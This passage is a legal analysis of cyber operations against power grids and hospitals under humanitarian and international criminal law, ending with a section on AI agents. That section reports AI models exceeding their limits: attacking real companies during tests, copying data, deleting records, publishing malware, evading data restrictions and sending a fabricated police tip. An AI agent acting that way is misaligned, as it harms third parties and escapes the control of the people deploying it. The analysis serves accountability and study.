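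A fixed rate would fit few real cases. Blinding the radar might save many aircraft one night and achieve nothing the next, although the patients' lives are worth the same on both nights. Commanders might also treat a published number as an allowance. Without a number, however, different commanders can reach different answers on the same facts, and outsiders can seldom check those answers because the information behind them usually stays secret.

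Lawyers disagree about what to do in close cases. Schmitt thinks it would be impractical to forbid an attack whenever the harm slightly outweighs the advantage, as in a "51-49" vote. He favours treating harm as excessive only if the imbalance is significant. The ICRC's 1987 commentary says that when there is reason to hesitate, the interests of civilians should prevail. Schmitt's approach would let a commander proceed in some cases where the commentary advises restraint.

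In the ventilator case, a 10% chance of killing 100 civilians would clearly be excessive if State A wanted only to embarrass State B's army by cutting power to a barracks. If the radar would otherwise guide missiles to dozens of aircraft, reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to cut the power, and a court would probably hesitate to call either decision unlawful.

### What the precautions change

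Article 57 of the Protocol sets out the attacker's duties of precaution. A presentation by IIHL (2021), an institute in Sanremo that teaches humanitarian law, divides them into seven. The table applies them to the radar station.

| Duty | What it could mean for the power cut |
|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Keep monitoring the outage and its effects on patients |
| Verify the target | Confirm that the radar is in use and that this line supplies it |
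| Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | Jam the radar, or disconnect only the station |
| Where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Disable the radar's data link instead |
| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | Drop the plan if the expected deaths are excessive |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Restore the power early if far more patients are at risk than the planners thought |
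| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Probably impossible before a surprise raid |

The 2013 *Tallinn Manual* gives feasibility as the general standard for these duties in operations that affect targets on land. States commonly take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. State A could therefore refuse to delay an urgent operation for months of testing, but it would struggle to justify leaving a tested tool unused.

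These duties apply even if the attack is proportionate. Suppose a court would accept the original plan, with its average of 10 deaths, because the radar was so important. State A must still use the restoration method if it can feasibly do so without losing the military advantage. If it doesn't, it breaks Article 57, even if the power comes back on time and nobody dies.

The method makes an overrun less likely but no less deadly, so State A needs another plan to save lives if one happens. The batteries should last four hours beyond the planned end of the outage, when the aircraft will have passed and secrecy will matter less. If the power has not returned by then, State A could tell the grid company what its code changed and how to undo it, or send a warning so that ambulances can collect patients.

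State B also has a duty to take what CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* calls "passive precautions", meaning steps to protect civilians under its control from the effects of enemy attacks. It could give the radar station its own power line, keep a list of ventilator users or distribute spare batteries. Even if State B does none of this, State A must still count the patients' expected deaths.

### The Caracas blackout

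American forces raided Caracas on 3 January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. Many accounts attribute the outage to a precise cyber operation, but the public evidence is mixed.

#### What officials said

Donald Trump told reporters that the lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". At the same press conference, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped by "layering" effects. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) notes that neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed that a cyber operation caused the outage.

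Unnamed officials told the *New York Times* that hackers had cut the power to most residents for only a few minutes and had also interfered with radar. Goodin (2026), in *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, reports that some districts near the military base where Maduro was seized stayed dark for three days. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* gives up to 36 hours, citing the same newspaper. Either outage would far outlast a six-hour battery.

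Trump later gave another explanation, a device called "The Discombobulator". According to Security Boulevard's *The Law of Cyberwar is Pretty Discombobulated* (2026), he described it as a "secret pulsed energy weapon" that had disabled Venezuelan equipment, and alluded to effects on the city's grid.

Later official statements have not settled the question. In June, Cyber Command's head told the Senate that his staff had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, but his description of the raid did not specify the effects (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). In September, the CIA's deputy director credited cyber operations with the intelligence that located Maduro (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). Hacking networks to find him would not have required cutting the power.

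#### The damaged substations

Photographs and videos show serious damage at three substations. CyberScoop describes wrecked equipment, oil leaks and what appear to be bullet holes. One site, Fuerte Tiuna, is a military installation. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in conflicts, published locations for the other two and reproduced a statement that the state electricity company, Corpoelec, issued the day after the raid. Corpoelec said the damage had put four high-voltage lines out of service. It had restored power to some areas but listed dozens still without it.

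Engineers who saw the footage told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a grid security company, asked why anyone planning to shoot at the substations would also need a cyber operation. One possible answer is that a cyber operation could have briefly cut power to an area while the aircraft approached, before gunfire or missiles kept the grid from recovering. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, also mentions graphite bombs, which short-circuit power equipment.

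Georgia Tech's *Hacking the Grid* takes the opposite view, attributing the blackout to manipulated control systems and ruling out bombed lines. That is hard to reconcile with the damage to the substations. Witnesses quoted by Aletihad (2026) saw an outage in the south of the city near a major base, roughly where the substation damage would be expected to cause one. The grid was also in such poor condition that some of it could have failed for other reasons. The physical damage is the best explanation for the long outages. Code may have caused the short ones, but no forensic evidence is public.

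#### What the planners needed to know

The dispute matters less for proportionality than for the reputation of American hackers. A ventilator stops whether an operator opens a breaker with code or a gunner destroys it, so the planners had to add up the harm from both. A tested way to restore power would have been little use to people whose substation the same raid had wrecked. In the ventilator example, the 2% estimate would no longer hold if the air force bombed the line that the engineers planned to restore.

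The planners would have needed to know which hospitals shared lines with their targets, whether each hospital's generators worked and how long they could run. They also had to consider home ventilators, dialysis and water pumps. Caixin's *Hoarding, Inflation and Fear* (2026) mentions a Caracas hotel that had neither power nor water the day after the raid. Corpoelec's list of districts still without power includes Ciudad Universitaria, a campus with one of the city's largest hospitals, but does not show whether the hospital itself lost power.

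A huge blackout in Venezuela in 2019 gave the planners clear notice of the danger. According to RUSI, it reportedly led to 26 deaths as hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. Maduro blamed an American cyber operation, but most experts blamed decaying infrastructure. That outage covered most of the country, so planners cannot simply apply its death toll to an outage in part of one city. But it showed that they should not assume Venezuelan hospitals have reliable backup power.

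Old equipment also makes any estimate less certain. RUSI argues that a neglected grid may be easier to break into, but that the effects are harder to calibrate and contain. If engineers cannot tell whether the chance of an overrun is 10% or 50%, expected deaths in the ventilator example could be anywhere from 10 to 50. But a retired admiral told CyberScoop that preparing such an operation takes months of studying the grid. Planners who spent that long learning which lines feed a base would have a good opportunity to find out which hospitals are on them.

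The military advantage needs the same scrutiny. Officials told the *New York Times* that darkness and radar interference helped the helicopters arrive undetected, which is a concrete gain. RUSI contends that the United States could have disabled the air defences by jamming or bombing them, even with the grid running. If jamming alone would have protected the helicopters just as well, Article 57 would have required the planners to leave the civilian power on.

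Nobody has publicly confirmed a death from the blackout. Whether the operation was lawful depends on what the planners expected and which precautions they took, and the United States has published neither.

### Ukraine, December 2015

There is no comparable doubt that hackers caused the power cut in Ukraine in December 2015. They used malware called BlackEnergy to enter power companies' office networks, and from there reached the systems that controlled the grid. They then used the companies' own controls to switch off the supply. Goodin reports that more than 225,000 people lost power for over six hours.

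The outage ended because grid workers, not the hackers, restored the supply by closing breakers by hand at the substations. Officials claim that in the Caracas operation, by contrast, the attackers controlled when the power returned. If an attacker's plan depends on the victim's engineers to restore power, the planners must consider whether those engineers will be able to reach the substations, which may be impossible during an air raid. An outage of just over six hours would have outlasted the batteries in the ventilator example.

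A year later, hackers cut power in Ukraine again, this time with Industroyer, malware that could send commands directly to grid equipment. Goodin notes that hackers could use it against many kinds of electrical systems around the world. They would still need a separate estimate of expected civilian deaths for each grid, because the number of patients at risk and the quality of their backup power vary from place to place.

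In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over both outages. If the 2015 operation was an attack in the war between Russia and Ukraine, it may have been unlawful however many civilian deaths were expected. A purely civilian grid is not a lawful target, and no military purpose for cutting power to those companies' customers is publicly known.

### Harm in other countries

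Grids and networks cross borders, so the people at risk may live in a country that is not at war. In CCDCOE's scenario, State A designs self-spreading malware to wreck State B's military command system. State A expects the malware may also ruin one civilian console in State B and many in neutral State C.

Views differ on whether State A must count the harm in State C. Under the view with more support, it must count all foreseeable civilian harm, wherever it occurs. Article 51 contains no geographical limit, and the diplomats who negotiated the Protocol rejected proposals to leave out harm far from the target. Under the other view, it must count only harm in the countries at war, because proportionality tolerates some civilian harm, and applying it in a neutral country could seem to extend that tolerance there.

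If 100 of the 500 ventilator users lived across the border in State C, the narrower view would count only 80 deaths in an overrun and eight on average. It would be odd if State A could make its operation look more proportionate by choosing a power line that also served a neutral country. The broader view avoids this by counting all 100 deaths in an overrun.

State C also has a complaint under the law of neutrality, which protects countries that stay out of a war. According to the scenario's analysis, State A's operation would probably pass the proportionality test because the damage to the consoles would not be excessive, but it would probably violate State C's neutrality because the harm there was foreseeable and more than trivial.

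### Whether a reversible operation is more humane

Soon after the Caracas raid, Healey (2026) argued in *The Case for Cyber Pressure Against Venezuela* that the United States should use cyber operations instead of further military strikes if Venezuela resisted its demands. Healey, who helped create the first American military cyber command in 1998, described these operations as nonlethal and reversible. He suggested locking government systems and perhaps disrupting the grid again, if lawyers found the civilian impact proportionate.

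If code can blind a radar for two hours, while a bomb would destroy a substation that takes weeks to rebuild, the duty to minimise civilian harm favours the code. In the ventilator example, the bomb would make an overrun almost certain and kill about 100 people. The cyber operation would kill an average of 10, or two with the tested restoration method.

A power cut is "reversible" only in its effect on equipment, since restoring the power does not revive a patient who died during the outage. Indirect effects are also harder to foresee than the blast of a bomb, because they depend on batteries, generators and the decisions of people whom the planners cannot see. RUSI considers cyber effects notoriously difficult to calibrate and thinks that bombing infrastructure offers more certainty, but greater certainty of destroying a substation does not protect the people who depend on it.

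In arguing that the operation would be effective, Healey says Venezuela would probably need more than 100 days to recover fully, partly because its defences are weak. A working decryption key might shorten this, but only if the United States handed it over in time. If the operation locked public hospitals' systems, the studies of ransomware deaths would make it hard to call the operation nonlethal.

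He also proposes disrupting targets repeatedly. If State A cut the power to the radar station ten times, with an independent 10% chance of an overrun each time, the chance of at least one overrun would be about 65%. Even with the tested method, it would be about 18%. An adviser who approved each outage separately could miss the campaign's overall risk of disaster.

Healey's examples of reasonable demands include oil worth $1.8 billion and the release of political prisoners, neither of which is a military advantage. If planners used a cyber operation to press for either one and expected it to kill civilians, the operation would be an attack, and they would have no military advantage to weigh against the deaths.

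If the planners of an operation expected no physical harm, the proportionality rule might not apply at all. Schmitt proposes that States fill this gap with a policy of refraining from operations whose concrete negative effects on civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete benefit for the conflict. His test would count disruption and inconvenience as well as physical harm, but it would also let States count political benefits if they were clearly connected with the conflict.

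Using a cyber operation to cut power from a substation can be more humane than bombing it, if the planners have tested how to restore the power. But if jamming the radar that the substation powers would achieve as much without interrupting anyone's electricity, the fact that a bomb would do more harm cannot justify the power cut.

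## Establishing the criminal responsibility of individuals

State A can break the rule of proportionality without any of its officers committing a crime. If its planners carelessly underestimate how many ventilator patients a power cut will kill, State A is responsible and owes State B reparation. To convict one of those planners, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt what that person did, knew and intended. A hacker whom no State controls can also commit a war crime for which no State is responsible.

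*Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026), a paper for the research institute Chatham House, examines how international criminal law applies to cyber operations. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), only natural persons can commit crimes. The Court can therefore try a programmer or a minister, but not State A, a software company or an AI system. The paper treats AI as a tool of the people who develop or use it.

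Governments have said little about individual criminal responsibility for cyber operations. Wilmshurst and her co-authors count more than 100 States that have published a position on international law in cyberspace, individually or through a regional statement. Only Austria's position refers to international criminal law.

### The Prosecutor's policy of December 2025

On 3 December 2025 the ICC's Office of the Prosecutor issued its *Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute*. According to the American Society of International Law, it is the first major policy by an international prosecutor's office on what new technologies mean for its work. It covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression committed or facilitated through digital means, as well as offences against the administration of justice, such as tampering with the Court's evidence. Ordinary hacking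 and fraud remain a matter for national courts. The Office promises to approach cyber cases "on an equal basis with other types of criminality", as quoted in GMA Integrated News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*.

The policy shows how the Prosecutor reads several disputed rules, though it creates no new crimes and does not bind the Court's judges. Wilmshurst and colleagues report that the Office considers a cyber operation an attack at least when its actual or potential effects, direct or indirect, include death, injury or damage to civilian objects. Lost functionality is enough if it could lead to such harm. The Office takes no position on whether data alone is an object, but says that deleting data could be a war crime if the deletion could kill civilians. A prosecutor who adopts these positions can charge a lethal operation without deciding whether France's or Israel's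 definition of an attack is better.

The Office's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes*, released for public comment in March 2025, gives more detailed examples. Several concern hospitals and power grids.

### The crimes a prosecutor could charge

The table lists five candidates for criminal responsibility for the death of the man who died while the hospital's laboratory system was locked. It leaves out the mental element, which needs separate treatment.

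| Crime | What the prosecutor must prove | The laboratory case |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful killing (war crime) | The accused caused the death of someone protected by the Geneva Conventions, in an international armed conflict | Doubtful, because the patient was not in enemy hands |
| Intentionally directing attacks against civilians, civilian objects or hospitals (war crime) | The accused directed an attack at one of them; nobody has to die | The best fit |
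| Launching a clearly excessive attack (war crime) | The expected civilian harm was clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage, in an international armed conflict; nobody has to die | Fits only if the real target was military |
| Murder (crime against humanity) | The accused caused a death as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population | Fits only if the lockout belonged to a wider campaign |
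| Genocide by conditions of life | The accused inflicted conditions calculated to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group physically, in whole or in part | Nothing suggests it |

A charge of wilful killing would not normally cover a civilian patient in his own country's hospital unless State A occupies the town. The Fourth Geneva Convention mainly protects civilians who are in the hands of a foreign party to the conflict. The charge might cover a wounded soldier in the same hospital, because the First Convention protects wounded soldiers even while their own side is treating them.

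Directing an attack at a hospital is easier to prove. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor points out in its draft that the crime of attacking civilians or civilian objects is complete when the attacker launches the attack. If the same holds for hospitals, the prosecutor would not have to show that the lockout killed the patient, and a finding that the patient would have died anyway, like the one in Düsseldorf, would not defeat the charge. The main legal risk is the meaning of "attack", because the Court's case law does not clearly support a definition based on effects. In *Ntaganda*, the judges refused to treat the looting of a health centre after an assault as an attack on it.

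Someone who targets carelessly may still face this charge. Under the Office's draft position, a person who intentionally releases a destructive worm that spreads indiscriminately may be guilty of attacking civilians if the worm can do enough harm.

The crime of launching an excessive attack is much narrower than the proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I. The harm must be "clearly" excessive, the judges compare it with the "overall" advantage, and the accused must have known that the attack would cause it. The Elements of Crimes, which help the judges interpret the Statute, add that the accused must have made the value judgement himself. Read literally, this gives a defence to a commander who honestly thought blinding a radar was worth 100 patients' lives.

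Murder can be a crime against humanity even in peacetime. Unlike in IHL, "attack" here means a course of conduct involving several killings or other listed acts, carried out under the policy of a State or an organisation. A cyber operation that kills very few people can still qualify if it is part of a larger attack. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor considers that a group of hackers could be such an organisation if it had sufficient resources, means and capacity. A ransomware gang that disables hospitals in peacetime may therefore fall within the Court's jurisdiction, but a gang that only wants money is unlikely to have a policy of attacking civilians.

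For genocide, Wilmshurst and colleagues imagine a government trying to wipe out a minority that orders its operators to disable the health network in the region where the group lives. A prosecutor would not have to show many deaths, but would have to show that the operators intended to destroy the group physically. Judges can infer this intent from circumstantial evidence such as a hate campaign on social media. In its draft, the Office considered it unlikely for now that anyone would commit genocide solely or primarily by cyber means.

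If the target is a waterworks, a prosecutor can also consider the war crime of starving civilians as a method of warfare. The crime covers depriving civilians of drinking water. The prosecutor must prove that the accused intended to starve them, but not that anyone starved.

### Why a foreseeable death may not be enough

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" for most of these crimes. A person intends a death if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". In *Lubanga* (2014), the Court's appeals chamber read these words as requiring virtual certainty.

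The "reasonably expected" test for an IHL attack depends on what an informed planner would have foreseen, whereas knowledge under Article 30 depends on what the accused actually knew. Article 30 also requires a far higher likelihood of harm. Israel's position on attacks refers to "some likelihood" of harm, but knowledge under Article 30 means knowing that a death will occur, not only that it is likely.

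The ventilator and hospital examples show how much this matters. For the figures below, we assume that the planners knew the risks and did not want anyone to die, and that deaths at different hospitals are independent.

| Operation | Average deaths | Chance that anyone dies | Aware that death will occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling one hospital | 0.5 | About 40% | No |
| Power cut with a 10% chance of outlasting all the ventilator batteries | 10 | About 10% | No |
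| Power cut that gives each of 500 patients a separate 2% risk of dying | 10 | Over 99.9% | Yes |
| Disabling forty hospitals | 20 | Over 99.9% | Yes |

The two power cuts kill the same number of people on average, and the proportionality rule requires planners to weigh the deaths in both. The second exposes each patient to a small separate risk, so its planners know that somebody will die. The planners of the first, which risks 100 lives at once, do not know this, so a commander who orders it has a better defence to murder. This seemingly odd result follows from a rule that requires knowledge and does not punish recklessness.

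A commander who has read the mortality studies and disables forty hospitals knows that patients will die. But the prosecutor would still need a named victim to win a murder conviction.

Proof of knowledge can come from the code. Wilmshurst and colleagues note that the designers of Stuxnet built it for industrial control systems, so they could hardly claim that its effects there were accidental. NotPetya, a destructive program seemingly meant for Ukrainian targets, spread to more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries, and its designers could more plausibly say they had not foreseen the full extent of its spread. If the code in the hospital searched specifically for transfusion records, its designer would struggle to claim he thought he was locking an office network.

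Other courts may accept a lower degree of fault. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber held in *Galić* (2006) that recklessness was enough for the customary crime of attacking civilians. National law may also punish negligent killing, the offence the Düsseldorf prosecutors investigated. The ICCBA, an association of lawyers who practise before the ICC, asked the Office during the consultation to say more about the "ordinary course of events", especially on foreseeability and AI.

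### The coder

Suppose the coder had seen the wards request matched blood before he locked the system. He meant to disable a hospital and knew the facts that made this dangerous, which supports a charge of directing an attack at it. A prosecutor has good grounds to argue that he need not also have been virtually certain that someone would die, because death is not an element of that crime, but the point is open to dispute.

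A murder charge would be harder to prove, even if the lockout was part of a wider campaign. On many nights no patient with unusual antibodies bleeds heavily, so the coder might have known only that a death was possible. The case against him would be stronger if he learned on the second day that one patient had died and others urgently needed blood, and still kept the system locked. If he had altered the recorded blood groups so that transfusions would kill, the prosecutor could argue that he meant to cause the deaths.

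If the code was meant for an army's stores system and its spread to the laboratory was unforeseeable, the coder lacked the necessary intent. If he knew the target but was following orders, Article 33 of the Rome Statute gives him a defence to a war crime only if the law obliged him to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to disable a working hospital would probably be manifestly unlawful.

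Teams often divide the work, with one person looking for weaknesses, another writing the malware and a third deciding when to use it. All three can be co-perpetrators if they shared a criminal plan and each made an essential contribution. If a technician stops the code in time, the charge may have to be attempt, which requires the accused to have begun the crime by taking a "substantial step". Wilmshurst and colleagues find it unclear whether writing the code would be enough, or whether someone would have to test it, trigger it or direct it at a target.

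### The commander

A commander who orders the lockout is responsible for ordering the crime, even if he gives the order by text message. If he knew that patients would die but told the coder that the system was a copy used for training, he could be guilty of committing the crime through an innocent person.

When there is no order, the prosecutor can turn to superior responsibility under Article 28. This has four requirements:

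- a subordinate committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction;
- the superior had effective control over that subordinate;
- the superior had the necessary knowledge or fault;
- the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish those responsible.

A military commander is at fault if he knew of the crime or "should have known". A civilian superior, such as the head of an intelligence agency, must have known of it or consciously disregarded information about it. A colonel could therefore be convicted for failing to ask questions in a case where a civilian director could not. Effective control is also easier to prove for the commander of a military unit than for the leader of a loose collective of hackers, because that leader may be unable to stop or punish anyone.

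The colonel can be liable for failing to prevent a crime only if his subordinates committed it. If his operators never asked what the laboratory did for patients, they may have lacked the intent for murder, in which case he cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. He might still be liable for their attack on a hospital.

The colonel's conduct during the four-day outage could be decisive. Once reports of the first death reach him, he can order the operators to unlock the system and have someone investigate them. If he does neither, the prosecutor has a much clearer case against him for the days that follow, at least if the continued lockout is a separate crime.

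### The supplier of infrastructure

State A's unit rented its servers from a hosting company. The Court cannot try the company, but it can try the director who approved the contract. Assistance under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute must be "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a director who only wants the rent lacks that purpose, even if he suspects what the unit is doing. English law, as Wilmshurst and colleagues explain, is stricter with suppliers. A supplier must intend to assist the crime, but he can be liable even if he does not care whether anyone commits it.

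Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributions to a group with a common criminal purpose, is the greater risk for the director. An intentional contribution is enough if he makes it knowing that the group intends to commit the crime. If he renews the unit's servers after learning that it is about to lock hospitals' systems, he could be liable even if he doesn't care whether the attack succeeds. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor suggested in its draft that this provision might be especially effective against people who facilitate cyber-enabled crimes.

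The final policy gives the Office a way to establish such knowledge. According to the text reproduced in the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025), the Office can contact a company or its staff directly to make them aware of their alleged involvement, which it calls "putting them on notice". A director who carries on after being notified will find it difficult to plead ignorance. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* advises IT providers to include the risk of complicity in their due diligence, because armed forces increasingly depend on them for security, storage and AI tools.

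The Office depends on such companies too. In *The OTP's Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes*, Pircher (2025) warns that many of the firms with the expertise to help its investigators also supply armed forces. She mentions Microsoft, a partner of the Office, and suggests that the Office rely more on independent investigators such as Bellingcat.

### Whether the policy stretches the crimes by analogy

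Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly, forbids them to extend it by analogy and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. *Cybercrime and international criminal law* raises the objection that treating deleted data or a disrupted system as equivalent to physical violence may conflict with this principle. A coder accused of locking a hospital's databases could argue that the States that adopted the Statute in 1998 criminalised only physical attacks on hospitals, such as shelling.

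In its draft, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor replied that the Statute's terms are neutral about technology, so ordinary interpretation is enough. It cited a Yugoslavia tribunal judge who wrote that the test was whether existing law was "reasonably capable of applying" to new circumstances, even if no court had yet applied it to them. Marko Milanovic, who led the drafting, defended this approach on Lawfare, using the example of murder by hacking air traffic control.

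The reply is convincing for murder, because the definition concerns the death and does not limit the means of causing it. It is somewhat weaker for attacks, but States largely agree that an operation can be an attack when its planners should expect it to kill. The objection is strongest when an operation disables a system but endangers nobody. The Office has declined to take a position on such operations, and Article 22 would favour the accused in these cases.

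### Which cases the Court can hear

The ICC normally has jurisdiction if the crime took place on the territory of a State that has joined the Statute, or if the accused is a national of such a State. According to the Office's draft, an operator in State A who attacks a hospital in State B commits the crime in both countries, as if he had fired a missile across the border. The Court can therefore have jurisdiction if State B is a member, even if State A is not. However, CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse* reports that, under the final policy, the Office does not consider the transit of data through a member's cables enough on its own to establish jurisdiction.

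These rules produce uneven results for the incidents described earlier. Venezuela was a member when American forces raided Caracas, so the Court could in principle examine war crimes there, although the United States has never joined. Israel, Lebanon and Syria are not members, which leaves most of the exploding-pager case outside the Court's territorial jurisdiction. The hackers who wiped Stryker's systems also blanked staff devices in Ireland, which is a member, although neither Iran nor the United States is.

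A case must also be grave enough for the ICC to hear. The Office of the Prosecutor considers the scale, nature, manner and impact of the crime, including knock-on effects on essential services. In 2014 the Prosecutor declined to investigate an Israeli raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza in which ten people died, because the potential cases were not sufficiently grave. Judges later asked the Prosecutor to reconsider, but the decision stood. In 2016 the Court convicted Ahmad al-Mahdi for attacks on historic buildings in Timbuktu, although that case involved no deaths. A cyber operation that caused one death in one hospital would probably not be grave enough on its own, but a campaign against forty hospitals might be. Pircher points out that harm in cyber cases can be difficult to quantify, so the mortality studies can help prosecutors establish gravity as well as knowledge.

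National courts have priority over the ICC, which may act only if the States with jurisdiction are not investigating or prosecuting the case, or are unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. State B could therefore try the operators itself, even for a single death. If the operators were soldiers of State A in a war, State B could not punish them merely for taking part in lawful hostilities, but this immunity does not cover war crimes.

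### What prosecutors have charged so far

The ICC has not publicly charged anyone with a crime committed through a cyber operation. When the policy appeared, CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* reported no publicly known ICC case that focused specifically on cyber-enabled crimes. The first such case is most likely to come from Ukraine. Reuters reported in June 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the Prosecutor was examining cyber operations there as possible war crimes. Just Security reports that the Office works with prosecutors from seven countries in a joint investigation team on Ukraine.

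Identifying the individual operator remains a major obstacle. Operators hide their identities, the evidence may be spread over several countries, and network companies routinely delete their logs. Investigators can sometimes name individual officers, as the 2020 American indictment over the Ukrainian power cuts shows, but prosecutors in that case charged them with conspiracy, computer fraud and related domestic offences, not war crimes.

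In the closest precedent at the ICC, judges issued arrest warrants in 2024 for four senior Russians, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The alleged crimes include directing attacks against civilian objects and causing clearly excessive civilian harm, neither of which requires proof that a particular patient died when the power failed. A prosecutor could bring the same two charges against someone who shut down the grid through a cyber operation, if the evidence showed who had done it and what they knew.

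## Applying the same steps to an AI agent

In every operation described so far, a person chose a target or approved someone else's choice. An AI agent is an AI system that acts in digital systems over many steps, with little or no human direction of each one. It could lock a hospital's laboratory even if no one chose that hospital. An adviser can still ask the same questions in the same order, but several of them depend on a State or a human decision, and either may be missing.

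### What agents have done so far

In September 2025 the American AI developer Anthropic detected an espionage campaign carried out largely through its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose roughly thirty targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, and only a few intrusions succeeded. The campaign disabled nothing, so it would not have been an IHL attack even in a war.

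In 2026 several companies reported that agents had entered real systems during tests, although the exercises had given them only fictional targets. In September, Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had to break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a secret. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

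Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for recklessly pursuing the task. One research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test conducted by the evaluation firm Irregular. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two, then stopped when it identified the companies as real. Sabin also mentions similar breaches involving models from OpenAI and Meta.

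Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds less serious cases from ordinary websites, some run by American government agencies. For example, Claude worked around data restrictions and submitted a sensitive form. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

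These accounts include no deaths or injuries. But deleting a hospital's antibody histories can kill patients, so the laboratory case needs little change to apply to an AI agent.

### An agent that a State uses in wartime

Suppose States A and B are at war, and a State A military unit tells an AI agent to disrupt supplies to State B's army. The agent finds that the army's stores system exchanges orders with the hospital laboratory. It locks the laboratory's system to stop the orders, and the bleeding man dies that night. Nobody in the unit knew that the laboratory was on the network.

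Investigators would establish the cause of death as before. They might have better evidence about the operation if State A shared it. Anthropic reconstructed its incidents from transcripts that record each action and the model's stated reasons. A similar record would show when the agent found the laboratory and whether it had identified the system as medical.

State A would have a weak argument that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, as a nurse's decision to poison the patient would. Unlike the nurse, who is a responsible adult whom a court can punish, the agent has no legal personality and was doing what the unit had launched it to do.

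#### Attribution

State A is also responsible for the unit's conduct, because the armed forces are an organ of the State. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that the rules on attribution are the same whether a human or a machine performed the act. A State remains responsible when its soldiers exceed their orders, so it would be odd if it could escape responsibility when its software exceeds its instructions.

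Investigators still have to show who used the agent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three findings: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Each must be proved separately. This matters for commercial agents because anyone can rent one. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the system was American and the suspected users were Chinese. Anthropic called the campaign "state-sponsored", but that is not a legal finding.

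Attribution is harder if State A hires a contractor and gives him no specific instructions. State B would then have to prove that State A had effective control over the operation. If the contractor launches an agent and leaves it to run unsupervised, State B may find little human direction of the operation.

#### What the planners should have expected

Using an agent does not change the definition of an attack. Major Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, reports on an expert panel in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). The panel reasoned that classification depends on an operation's consequences, so the use of AI may be irrelevant. The objective "reasonably expected" test still applies because the planners are still human.

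What they should foresee depends on how much they left to the agent. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes five levels of instruction, and the table shows how each applies to the laboratory.

| Level | What the unit specifies | Example | Who chose the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target, the method and every step | "Run this code on the laboratory's server at midnight" | The unit |
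| 2 | The target and the type of method | "Use stolen passwords to lock the laboratory's system" | The unit |
| 3 | The target | "Disable the laboratory's system" | The unit |
| 4 | A range of possible targets | "Disrupt the hospital" | The agent, inside a hospital that the unit chose |
| 5 | An objective | "Disrupt supplies to State B's army" | The agent |

If the unit names the laboratory or the hospital, it has chosen a protected target, and the agent's independence is no defence. At level 5 the unit instead chose to let software select targets on networks that might include hospitals. Its planners should have asked what the agent could reach and how reliably it avoided medical systems.

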